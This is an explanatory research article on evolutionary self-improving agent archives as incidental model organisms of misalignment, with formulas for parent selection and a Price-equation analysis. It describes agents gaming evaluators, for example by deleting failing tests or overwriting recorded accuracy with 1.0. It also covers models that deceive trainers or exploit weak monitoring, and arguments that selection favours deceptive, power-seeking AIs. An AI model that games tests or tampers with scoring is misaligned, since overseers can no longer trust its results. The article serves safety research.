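# What self-modifying agent archives reveal about selection and misalignment

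## Agent archives and model organisms of misalignment

An agent archive is the collection of variants that an evolutionary AI system stores during a run. Each variant is an agent or program with its own code and score. A language model edits a stored variant, an automatic test (the evaluator) scores the result, and the system adds it to the archive as a possible parent for later variants. Examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents; ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which searches for agent designs; and AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs.

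Developers built these systems to produce better agents and programs, but in some runs, variants earned high scores by exploiting the evaluator without doing the intended task. This is a small case of misalignment, in which an AI system does something other than what its developers intended. The archives therefore contain unintended examples similar to what safety researchers call model organisms of misalignment, which are misaligned systems made on purpose for study.

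### Agents, scaffolds and frozen models

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. For tasks that take many steps, developers wrap the model in ordinary software.

In a bug-fixing agent, for example, software sends the model a bug report and a list of available commands. If the model replies with a request to open a file, the software adds the file's contents to the conversation and calls the model again. If the next reply requests a change to line 40, the software makes the change, runs the project's tests and sends back the results. This continues until the model outputs a final answer or time runs out. The agent is this whole system, and the scaffold is everything in it except the model: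 the code, prompts and tools.

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are used inconsistently. Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory rules that shape what the model sees, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. But many products, and many research papers from 2026, use "harness" for everything except the model, which is also the broad sense of "scaffold". Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, so a score applies to the combination.

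*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at round *t* of its development as Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ). S stands for assets such as memory, skills and tools, H for the architecture that organises the work, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. S and H together make up the scaffold. When a model is frozen, θ stays the same throughout the run and only S and H can change. AlphaEvolve falls outside this scheme, as Zhou and colleagues note, because its search changes programs that solve a task, not the agent that writes them.

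Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept their models frozen in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because training them takes a great deal of computing power. The edits that are still possible with frozen models can be quite modest. One edit swapped a command that overwrote whole files for one that replaces a single passage.

Freezing the model also makes it easier to look for misalignment later, because a parent and its offspring then differ only in code and text that a person can read, whereas a parameter update changes billions of numbers. But freezing doesn't remove the model's own tendencies, which every variant that runs on it shares.

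### The archive as a population

*AgentDiscover* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a search algorithm selects past candidates, a language model writes a new candidate from them, an evaluator scores it, and the system records the result, typically in an archive. Parent selection is the rule that decides which variants the model edits next and how often. A variant's lineage is the chain of ancestors from the first agent to that variant.

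These are biological words, and they fit rather literally. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the principles apply to any entities that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrected one detail. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring and that height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if everyone in it reproduces equally, so the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. With that correction, the conditions and their counterparts in an archive are these:

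1. Variation: members of the population differ in some trait. In an archive the language model's edits supply the differences. One variant retries a failed task, say, and another gives up.
2. Inheritance: parents and offspring are more alike in that trait than individuals drawn at random from different generations. A new variant in the Darwin Gödel Machine is its parent's code plus an edit, and most of the code comes through unchanged.
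3. Differences in reproduction: individuals with some versions of the trait leave more offspring than others. Parent selection does this work in an archive, usually by picking high scorers more often.

Selection does not require death, so it can happen in an archive that keeps its weak variants. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every variant that still runs and can still edit code, however poor its score. Lewontin described the equivalent case in biology, where two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Likewise, a weak variant stays in the archive but has few or no descendants.

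It also matters little that people designed the test, since Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for biological theory. The source of the variation matters more. In the textbook account, mutations arise regardless of whether they help. A language model that edits a scaffold has usually processed a record of the parent's failures first, and its edits tend towards changes that might raise the score. Godfrey-Smith accepts that Darwinian evolution can work with directed variation of this kind, but adds that selection may then explain less of the outcome. An archive can therefore meet all three conditions even when a particular trait comes mainly from the model that wrote it.

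*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) had already applied the conditions for natural selection to AI on a much larger scale. It argued that AI agents which are more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving are more likely to replace humans and other AIs. An archive is easier to observe than a population spread over a whole economy, because it is small and records the parent, code and score of each member.

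### Evaluation gaming

Evaluation gaming means raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. For example, an evaluator might score bug-fixing agents by the share of a project's tests that pass. If an edit adds the line "delete any test that still fails" to a variant's prompt, the pass rate goes to 100 percent but the bugs stay in the program. Because the evaluator measures only the pass rate, the variant becomes a favoured parent, and its offspring inherit that line.

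Nothing in this definition requires an intention to cheat. The line about deleting tests might have come from a clumsy attempt to tidy up.

The literature has several names for the phenomenon. Zhang and colleagues call it "objective hacking", meaning optimising the measurable objective instead of solving the underlying problem. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which presents a later self-improving agent, describes the same incidents in the Darwin Gödel Machine as "reward hacking". That term comes from reinforcement learning, in which training shifts a model's parameters towards whatever earns reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and uses "specification gaming" for what they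 do once in use. On this stricter usage, a frozen model does no reward hacking during an archive run, because the run selects among scaffolds instead of training the model.

"Harness tampering" overlaps with evaluation gaming. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) use the term for edits that break an integrity condition on how a system runs, scores, selects or records variants, or on what it passes to later rounds. Their opening example is a two-line change, hidden among harmless edits, that overwrites the recorded accuracy with a fixed 1.0. That edit is also evaluation gaming, but tampering need not raise any score, because Wang and colleagues judge an edit by the visible difference in the code, not by what the model intended or whether the variant benefited. An agent can also game an evaluation without tampering, by exploiting a badly chosen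 test while leaving the testing code intact.

### The 2023 proposal

In biology, a model organism is a species that researchers study to learn about others. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the standard example in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Researchers deliberately infect a mouse with a disease and then test treatments on it.

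Hubinger and colleagues had made the case for doing the same with AI in 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They worried most about models that trick the people training them. A model might perform well in training only to reach deployment, where it would pursue some other goal. Or it might behave well under close monitoring and exploit its reward wherever monitoring was weak. Nobody had seen either happen, even in a toy setting, so researchers were choosing their projects largely on philosophical grounds. Researchers also couldn't rely on waiting for a natural case, because a model that deceives well goes unnoticed. The paper therefore proposed making models deceptive on purpose, so that researchers would know the deception was there.

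One suggested set-up closely resembles evaluation gaming in an archive. Researchers give a model that writes and runs code access to the function that computes its reward, train it to maximise that reward, and check whether it learns to rewrite the function. In a harder version, they penalise rewriting during training, tell the model that nobody will monitor it in deployment, and check whether it resumes rewriting the function once deployed.

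The group hoped to use experiments like this to learn what causes the failures. They pictured a "phase diagram" showing how the likelihood of misalignment changes with, for instance, how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour or how much the model knew about its own situation. They also wanted to test safety techniques by building a deceptive model and checking whether red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or inspection of the model's internals catches it. Their last aim was political. They argued that laboratories and governments would accept burdensome restraint more readily if the evidence were as strong as the evidence of ozone damage that preceded the Montreal Protocol.

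A demonstration proves more when researchers did less to produce the behaviour. At the bottom of the proposal's scale, a model shows the behaviour only after explicit training or prompting to do so, which proves little more than that the behaviour is possible. Further up, the behaviour appears in a set-up that makes it especially likely, then under ordinary training, and at the top despite training designed to prevent it. Only results near the top provide much evidence about what will happen to developers who are trying to avoid the failure. The plan was to begin with heavy "spoonfeeding" and reduce it step by step.

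Hubinger and colleagues conceded that there is "a real risk" that misalignment produced in the laboratory has a different cause from misalignment that arises in practice, so a fix that works in the laboratory may fail elsewhere. Their answer was to induce each failure in many different ways and look for results common to all of them. Later work suggests that this concern was justified. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results (conclusions about a model's internal workings) depend strongly and unpredictably on the recipe used to train the organism.

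### Organisms by design and by accident

Researchers value deliberately built model organisms because their defects are known. The experiments in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) needed misaligned models to start from. Natural cases were a poor choice because the truth about them is often unknown and other influences are hard to control, so the researchers induced the failures themselves. One of their models learned five specific exploits, including hard-coding the answers to test cases and picking lenient graders. Because the researchers had induced this behavior, they knew that the gaming was real and where it came from.

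An incidental organism is a system built for another purpose that turned out to show the failure. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger allowed for such systems when he said that his team sets out to "purposely build or discover" situations in which models misbehave. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, most of them from research with unrelated aims, and largely left out staged demonstrations. One classic example is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its developers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

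The objection about artificial causes does not apply to accidents of this sort, since nobody was steering towards the failure. But there is usually no comparison run without the suspected cause, and researchers tend to write up the striking cases, so the number of uneventful runs is unknown. Even the basic facts can be in doubt. Wang and colleagues found that real edits from self-improving agents come with no verified labels, so they had to plant tampering in recorded edits to measure how well auditors detect it.

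Agent archives are incidental model organisms with unusually good records. An archive such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's preserves the sequence of edits, whereas the CoastRunners agent left behind a set of trained parameters. A researcher can therefore find the variant in which a gaming trait first appeared and count its descendants. Such a trait is also more consequential than a single act of cheating, because later variants inherit it and build on it. Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark misses properties that people care about, the self-improvement loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations".

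The comparison with the 2023 proposal is limited. Hubinger and colleagues wanted examples of models that deceive their trainers, and they noted that good examples of reward hacking on obviously flawed reward functions already existed. A scaffold that games a weak evaluator is another example of such reward hacking. It may involve no hidden goal, and the defect may lie entirely in a few lines of code around an unchanged model. An archive can add evidence about whether repeated selection on a score produces variants that game it.

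What that evidence shows depends on two questions. The first is whether selection produced the gaming. A trait may be common in an archive because it raised its carriers' scores and so gave them more offspring, because the language model keeps writing it, or because it happened to appear in a lineage that succeeded for other reasons. The builders designed their runs to find better agents and programs, so the second question is what a proper experiment would have needed to tell these explanations apart.

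## How the systems create, score and keep variants

To judge whether selection spread a gaming trait, a researcher has to know what a variant passes to its offspring, what writes the changes, what the evaluator scores, which variants stay available as parents, and what a variant can edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and ADAS differ on most of these points. So do AFlow, a related system that searches for good sequences of language-model calls, and Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

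### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with a single coding agent. It consists of a frozen model and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views and overwrites files. Its score is the share of tasks it solves on a coding benchmark, either SWE-bench (real issues from Python projects) or Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent:

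1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent. It receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and it proposes one improvement, written up as a feature request that a software engineer could act on.
3. The parent receives this request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own. The edited copy is the new agent.
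4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, which check that it can still edit a codebase. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40 percent of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, so the rest could not reproduce. This last check is also a form of selection, though cruder than selection on the score. It removes broken agents, but a trait that games the score passes as easily as a real improvement if it leaves the editing tools intact.

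Three things contribute to each edit, although the name suggests an agent that improves itself unaided. The o1 model chooses what to change, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code, and the parent's scaffold determines which tools Claude has. If a gaming trait appears in a new agent, it might have started in o1's proposal or in how Claude carried it out. A researcher would need both o1's diagnosis and the code to tell which.

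The diagnosis step could also allow cheating. Agents never see the benchmark's private tests while they attempt a task, but o1 sees them afterwards, along with the test results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that one could hard-code the solutions this way. They prompted o1 to propose only improvements that would help on any project, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes by hand.

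An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but it cannot change how the system maintains the archive or picks parents, because that code is outside the agent's own codebase. The paper is less clear about whether an agent can modify the evaluator. Its safety discussion limits self-modification to the agent's own code, while its ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses".

### How it picks parents

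The selection rule uses two numbers for each agent: its score α, between 0 and 1, and the number n of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. The first factor rises with the score along an S-shaped curve, from 0.007 for an agent that solves nothing to 0.5 for one that solves half its tasks, and then levels off just below 1. The second factor shrinks as the agent has children. One working child halves the weight and four cut it to a fifth. No factor ever reaches zero, so even a very poor agent keeps some chance of reproducing.

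Suppose that agent A solves 50 percent of its tasks and agent B solves 30 percent. Their first factors are 0.50 and 0.12. If neither has children, the system picks A 81 percent of the time. Once A has four working children its weight is 0.50 / 5 = 0.10, and B becomes the slightly likelier parent of the two, at 54 percent. (A's children would be in the archive as well, but the comparison between A and B stays the same.)

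If we add agent C, whose code contains a trick that makes it pass every test, the formula would give it a weight of 0.99. But C never becomes a parent, because the system excludes agents with a perfect score. This exclusion fits the rest of the design, since the diagnosis starts from a failed task and C has none. The test-deleting agent from the previous section would also have the top score in this archive and leave no descendants.

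A slightly less effective trick would spread much further. If C fails one task out of 60, it becomes eligible and is picked 82 percent of the time over A (with its four children) and B. Its first working child halves C's weight. But if the child inherits the trick, it enters the archive with a weight of 0.99, and C and its child together have an 87 percent chance of supplying the next parent. The penalty for having children therefore limits how often an individual agent is picked, but does little to limit the lineage through which an inherited trick spreads.

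The reward for gaming also depends on the agent's starting score. A trick that lifts the score from 20 to 50 percent multiplies the agent's weight by more than ten, whereas one that lifts it from 70 to 99 percent increases the weight by only 13 percent. The best score in the SWE-bench run rose from 20 to 50 percent, so the whole run stayed in the range where weight rises steeply with score. Luck also has a larger effect in that range. An agent that solves 28 tasks out of 60 has a weight about 55 percent higher than one that solves 24, and because the models' answers vary between attempts, some differences of that size will be due to chance.

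Zhang and colleagues also tried two other selection rules. One always picked the highest scorer and performed much worse than the full system. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents. A rule that builds only on the current highest scorer tends to abandon such agents.

The other comparison removed the archive and always edited the latest agent that could still edit code. Under that rule the score has almost no influence on which agent gets edited next, so this is the closest the paper comes to a run without selection on the score. But the comparison also removes the choice among many lineages, so any difference from the full system could come from either change.

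### AlphaEvolve

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the variants are programs that solve a particular problem, such as scheduling jobs in a data centre. The user supplies a complete but possibly very simple program and uses special comments to mark the blocks of code that the system may change (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The rest of the program stays fixed. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers for the system to maximise.

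The system then samples a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as "inspirations". It puts all of them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for improvements. The model replies with a list of edits, each specifying a passage in the parent and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the result and records the new program. The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large volume of suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

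A new AlphaEvolve program inherits nearly all its code from one parent, but it can also borrow from the inspirations in the prompt, so its recorded lineage may leave out the source of an idea. The parent is only text in the prompt, whereas a parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine supplies the tools and workflow that produce its child. An AlphaEvolve program therefore can't contain a better or worse method of writing offspring, though it can contain a trick that exploits a flaw in the evaluator.

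An optional feature lets a language model write some of the prompt's instructions. The system then evolves these instructions in a second database alongside the programs, so they also change during the run.

A carelessly written evaluator can reward programs that don't solve the problem. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a search for the largest graph (a network of points and lines) with some property. The evaluator runs the program to obtain a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size. Without the check, any program that returned an enormous graph would win. In their work on matrix multiplication, the evaluator rounded each number in a candidate solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking the solution. This prevented programs from scoring with solutions that were only approximately right.

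In the commercial version, users run the evaluator on their own machines and send the scores back, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three stages. The evaluator first checks the program's syntax and looks for security violations without running its main logic, and a program that fails gets a huge penalty, such as minus one trillion. The evaluator then runs the program in isolation on functional tests and reduces the penalty according to the share it passes. Only correct programs reach the last stage, which measures the quality the user wants, such as speed.

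Partial credit in the middle stage lets the search make progress while programs are still broken. But if the tests are weak, a program can score higher by passing more of them without getting any closer to correct behaviour. The evaluator also returns written notes on failures, which go into later prompts, so it affects what the model writes next as well as which programs reproduce. The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the test results go to o1.

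AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing parents is much less clear than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to a range of mathematical problems, describes the model as mutating "some of the better-performing programs". Novikov and colleagues give no formula, but they report that the database uses an algorithm inspired by two established methods, MAP-Elites and island models.

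MAP-Elites sorts solutions into a grid by their features and keeps the best one found for each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as possible features. A short program then competes mainly with other short programs and can survive even if a long one scores higher. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately, with occasional transfers between them. Both methods keep the population varied, and they should also slow the spread of a program that games the scoring, because it would take over its own cell or island before reaching others.

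Sources differ on which programs the database keeps. Novikov and colleagues write that "promising" solutions go in, while according to the encryption paper, only top-ranked programs that are correct do. According to Google Cloud's documentation, every program joins the selection pool once it has a score. If low-scoring programs never enter the database, anyone counting gaming programs there will miss the failed attempts, and gaming will look more successful than it was. The commercial service logs the source code of every program it generates, so a user could count from the log instead.

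### ADAS and AFlow

ADAS is the name of a research area, but most later papers also use it for Meta Agent Search, the algorithm that Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) proposed in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. In Meta Agent Search, a fixed designer model, called the meta agent, writes every new agent. In their experiments on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, the meta agent was GPT-4 and the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

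In the main ARC experiment, the archive started with five hand-designed agents, though it can also start empty. In each of 25 iterations, the designer read the archive, described an idea for a new agent and wrote it as a single Python function. It then reviewed the design twice to make sure the idea was new. The system tested the agent on 20 puzzles, five times each to reduce the effect of chance. If the code crashed, the designer had up to five attempts to repair it. The system then added the agent and its score to the archive.

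Here the designer is a language model whose prompt contains earlier agents with their scores and an instruction to produce something both effective and interestingly new. The designer chooses what to reuse from those agents, and no parent is drawn. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes the general loop and includes a step that selects which part of the archive to show, but the language model still chooses what to copy. High-scoring agents presumably have more influence, though no formula sets how much.

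Ancestry is hard to trace in an ADAS archive. Hu and colleagues' best ARC agent used a complex feedback mechanism that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12. They compared this to crossover in biology, where offspring mix genes from two parents. A gaming trait could spread in the same way, without coming from a single parent. A researcher who found the trait in ten agents would have trouble showing whether the designer copied it from a successful agent or came up with it independently each time.

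AFlow, from a different research group, also has a fixed designer but chooses its parents by a formula. Its variants are workflows, in which ordinary code connects a series of language-model calls. One workflow might have a model write five answers, pick the best and then revise it. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the model, its randomness setting and the output format, so only the prompts, the connecting code and the choice of ready-made components could change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, while other models, such as GPT-4o mini, usually ran the workflows.

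The search keeps a tree in which each node is a complete workflow. To choose the next parent, the system considers the current top scorers and the original blank workflow. Workflow i, with score sᵢ, has the probability

P(i) = 0.2 × 1/n + 0.8 × e^(0.4(sᵢ − sₘₐₓ)) / Σⱼ e^(0.4(sⱼ − sₘₐₓ))

where n is the number of workflows under consideration and sₘₐₓ is the best score among them. The first term shares out a fifth of the probability equally. The second shares out the rest according to score.

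How strongly this formula favours high scorers depends on the scale of the scores. If two workflows solve 80 and 75 percent of their problems, the better one is picked 80 percent of the time when scores run from 0 to 100. When scores run from 0 to 1, it is picked 50.4 percent of the time, which is almost random. To know how strongly a run favoured high scorers, a researcher therefore has to check the code as well as the equation.

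This rule restricts workflows that cheat successfully less than the Darwin Gödel Machine's does, because it doesn't penalize workflows for having many children or exclude those with perfect scores. But weak workflows, except the blank one, stop reproducing as soon as they fall out of the top group.

Before each edit, the designer is also given every earlier change to the chosen parent, whether each change helped or hurt, and logs that compare the workflow's answers with the expected ones. These logs make it possible in principle to write known answers into a prompt, much as the private tests do in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues kept 80 percent of each dataset for a final test, where memorised answers would not help.

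To select workflows using a sensitive set of problems, they ran the blank workflow five times and kept the problems on which its results varied most. A better workflow can readily change the results on such problems, but so can luck, which is a good reason to test each new workflow five times and average the results, as they did.

### Hyperagents

In the systems described so far, at least part of the procedure that writes the edits stays fixed. The fixed parts are the designers in ADAS and AFlow, the models and prompt-building code in AlphaEvolve, and the diagnosis by o1 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, wanted to remove this limit in *Hyperagents*. They worried in particular that an agent could get better at a task, such as writing poetry, without getting better at editing its own code.

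A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work that is scored, and the meta agent writes the next variant. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left. It is also told to modify any part of the codebase, including its own code. Both parts start very simple. The first task agent passes its input to a frozen model and returns the reply.

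Over a run, some meta agents gained code that recorded scores across generations and checked whether the scores were improving. Others gained a memory file with notes for later edits. One note recorded that a recent change had made a paper-reviewing agent accept 94 percent of submissions, and included a target for correcting this. Later variants can therefore receive written advice on what to try next as well as code.

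The score comes only from the task agent. The meta agent enters the archive as part of the same program, and its quality shows only later, in its descendants' performance. A flawed meta agent could therefore spread for a while because the task agent beside it scores well. The same arrangement also lets good editing procedures build up, and there is evidence that they did. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a new kind of task, transferring only the meta agent preserved nearly all of the benefit.

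Parent selection works as it did in the earlier system. A hyperagent's chances of being selected rise with its score and fall with the number of its children that compiled successfully. Testing again happens in stages, and a hyperagent that does badly on the first few tasks gets zero for all the tasks it never attempted. In runs that combined two kinds of task, such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, a hyperagent that failed the first stage on one kind did not get a full evaluation on either.

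In the main experiments, hyperagents could not edit the selection rule or the evaluation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept parent selection fixed to isolate the effects of self-modification, and tried an editable version only in preliminary work. The restriction also makes the archive easier to interpret, because an agent that could rewrite the selection rule might improve its chances of reproducing without raising its score. The researchers also hid the final test tasks from the agents, which they say prevents direct leakage but "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy".

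### The five systems compared

In each system's main design, variants cannot access the parent selection process and are not meant to access the evaluator. Whether they can access the evaluator depends on how well the developers isolate the variants' code from the code that scores them. The table shows the arrangements in the main experiments.

| System | What offspring inherit | Who writes the changes | What earns the score | Which variants stay and reproduce | What a variant can edit |
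|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | One parent's agent code, plus an edit | o1 proposes; the parent agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries it out | Share of coding tasks solved | All that can still edit code stay; high scorers with few children reproduce most; perfect scorers never do | Its own prompts, tools and workflow |
| AlphaEvolve | One parent's program, plus ideas from others in the prompt | A fixed mix of language models | One or more numbers from the user's evaluator | Accounts differ on which stay; grid and islands preserve variety; better programs reproduce more | Nothing; the models edit only the marked blocks |
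| ADAS | Whatever the designer copies from the archive | A fixed designer model | Performance on validation tasks | Tested agents stay; the designer decides which to build on | Nothing; the designer writes each new agent |
| AFlow | One parent's workflow, plus a record of earlier edits to it | A fixed designer model | Average over five runs on validation problems | Only the top scorers and the blank workflow reproduce | Nothing; the designer changes prompts, code and components |
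| Hyperagents | One parent's task agent and meta agent, with any stored notes | The parent's own meta agent | The task agent's performance | Evaluated variants stay; high scorers with few working children reproduce most | Its whole codebase, including the procedure that writes edits |

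## Theory: separating selection from the language model's own habits

A gaming trait can become common through selection or because the language model keeps writing it into variants whose parents lacked it. Biologists call a systematic difference between parents and offspring transmission bias, and here the bias comes from the model that writes the edits. If the model writes gaming edits regardless of which parent it receives, a better selection rule won't stop it from doing so.

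The number of gaming variants doesn't show whether gaming spread through selection or through the language model's own habits. Suppose every variant leaves exactly one offspring, so there is no selection. Suppose also that the model adds gaming to a tenth of the offspring of honest parents and never removes it. If 10 percent of variants game at the start, 69 percent will after ten generations.

### The Price equation

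George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides the change in a trait's average, from parents to offspring, into a selection term and a transmission term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is a parent's value for the trait. For gaming, it is 1 if the parent games and 0 if it does not.
- z̄ is the average of z over all parents, which here is the share that game. Δz̄ is the change in that share between the parents and their offspring.
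- w is the number of offspring a parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value.
- E means the average over all parents.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals E(w × z) − w̄ × z̄. It is positive when parents with the trait leave more offspring than average.

Suppose one of ten parent agents games its evaluation. It leaves three offspring, all of which also game it. The nine honest parents leave one offspring each, and on average a tenth of those game the evaluation because the language model wrote the trick into them.

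| Parents | Number | z | w | Gaming offspring (expected) | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Honest | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 of 9 | 0.1 |

There are 12 offspring, so w̄ = 1.2. Only the gaming parent contributes to E(w × z), which is 3/10 = 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 − 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the selection term is 0.18/1.2 = 0.15. Only the honest parents contribute to E(w × Δz), which is 0.9/10 = 0.09, so the transmission term is 0.09/1.2 = 0.075. Gaming therefore rises from 10 to 32.5 percent, with 15 percentage points from selection and 7.5 from transmission. A direct count gives the same result, since 3.9 out of 12 is 32.5 percent.

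The transmission term is a net figure, so gains and losses of the trait can offset each other. If one of the gaming parent's three offspring had stopped gaming, the term would be slightly negative (−0.8 points), even though the model would still be adding gaming to a tenth of honest lineages. Researchers should therefore report separately how often edits add the trait and how often they remove it.

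The equation also covers only one generation at a time. If the model first writes a trick in round five, the trick's appearance counts as transmission, and any extra offspring that agents using it have in later rounds count as selection. Selection can't spread a trick that the model never writes, so the totals for a whole run don't cleanly separate the model's contribution from the selection rule's.

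### Archives that keep every variant

The Price equation compares parents with the offspring that replace them, but in an archive the parents stay. The simplest solution is to count each surviving variant as one of its own offspring, an exact copy. In the example, the gaming parent then has four offspring and each honest parent has two. The archive now holds 22 variants, of which 4.9 game, so the gaming share rises from 10 to 22.3 percent. Selection contributes 8.2 points of that rise and transmission 4.1. Both terms are smaller because the old variants dilute the new ones, but selection still accounts for two thirds of the change.

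Most archives grow by one variant at a time, which makes the calculation even easier. When a new variant joins an archive of N variants, the two terms reduce to:

selection = (z of the parent − z̄) / (N + 1)

transmission = (z of the child − z of the parent) / (N + 1)

Suppose that 4 variants out of 20 game, and the next one to join also games. The share rises from 20 to 23.8 percent whether or not the parent gamed. If the parent gamed, all 3.8 points come from selection. If the parent was honest, transmission adds 4.8 points and selection subtracts 1.0, because the system picked an honest parent. Adding up these contributions over a run gives the total effects of selection and transmission. It also avoids the bias in comparing how many children each variant has in the final archive. Early variants have had more rounds in which to reproduce, so a trick that appeared late will look unsuccessful.

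The system picks parents partly at random, so some of the selection term is luck, which biologists call drift. Where the selection rule is an explicit formula, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a researcher can remove the luck by replacing the parent's z with the probability of picking a gaming parent. If the four gaming variants together have a 50 percent chance of being picked, selection's expected contribution in that round is (0.5 − 0.2)/21, or 1.4 points. It would be zero if every variant were equally likely to be picked.

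Two features of these systems can make selection or copying look like transmission bias. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine's check that new agents can still edit code. A gaming edit may be a single line in a prompt, which is less likely to break an agent than a new tool would be. Gaming would then be more common among the agents that enter the archive than among all those the model wrote, and counting only the survivors would wrongly attribute the check's effect to the model. Counting the discarded agents too, and treating the check as its own round of selection, avoids this error.

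The other feature is that a program can borrow from programs other than its recorded parent. If an AlphaEvolve program copies a cheating trick from one of its "inspirations" and its recorded parent doesn't cheat, the trick looks like the language model's invention. In ADAS, the calculation is hardly possible unless someone decides by hand which earlier agents count as parents.

### Hitchhiking

A positive selection term means that gaming variants left more offspring than average, but not that gaming was the reason. Suppose that one edit gives an agent a much better tool for changing files, and the next adds a line that hides error messages. The agent's descendants inherit both, so the line spreads through the archive with the tool even if it has no effect on the score. This is called hitchhiking, and the covariance for a hitchhiking trait can be as large as for a trait that itself increases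 the number of offspring.

Unlike a fossil record, an archive lets a researcher remove a trait from an agent and run the evaluator again. If an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine scores 50 percent with a trick that games the evaluator and 48 percent without it, the trick raised the score factor in the agent's selection weight only from 0.45 to 0.50, and the agent would have reproduced nearly as well without it. If the score drops to 20 percent without the trick, the factor falls to 0.05, and gaming explains most of the agent's success. The comparison needs repeated evaluations because a two-point difference could easily be noise.

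Without such a test, the number of carriers is weak evidence. Thirty gaming variants descended from one ancestor are one case of a gaming lineage doing well, and another run might have gone differently.

### Are the archives Darwinian?

Researchers disagree about how much the theory of natural selection can predict when intelligent agents guide the process. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Natural selection has tended to produce selfish organisms, with altruism arising only under special conditions. Hendrycks therefore expects competition between companies and between countries to produce AIs that deceive people and seek power.

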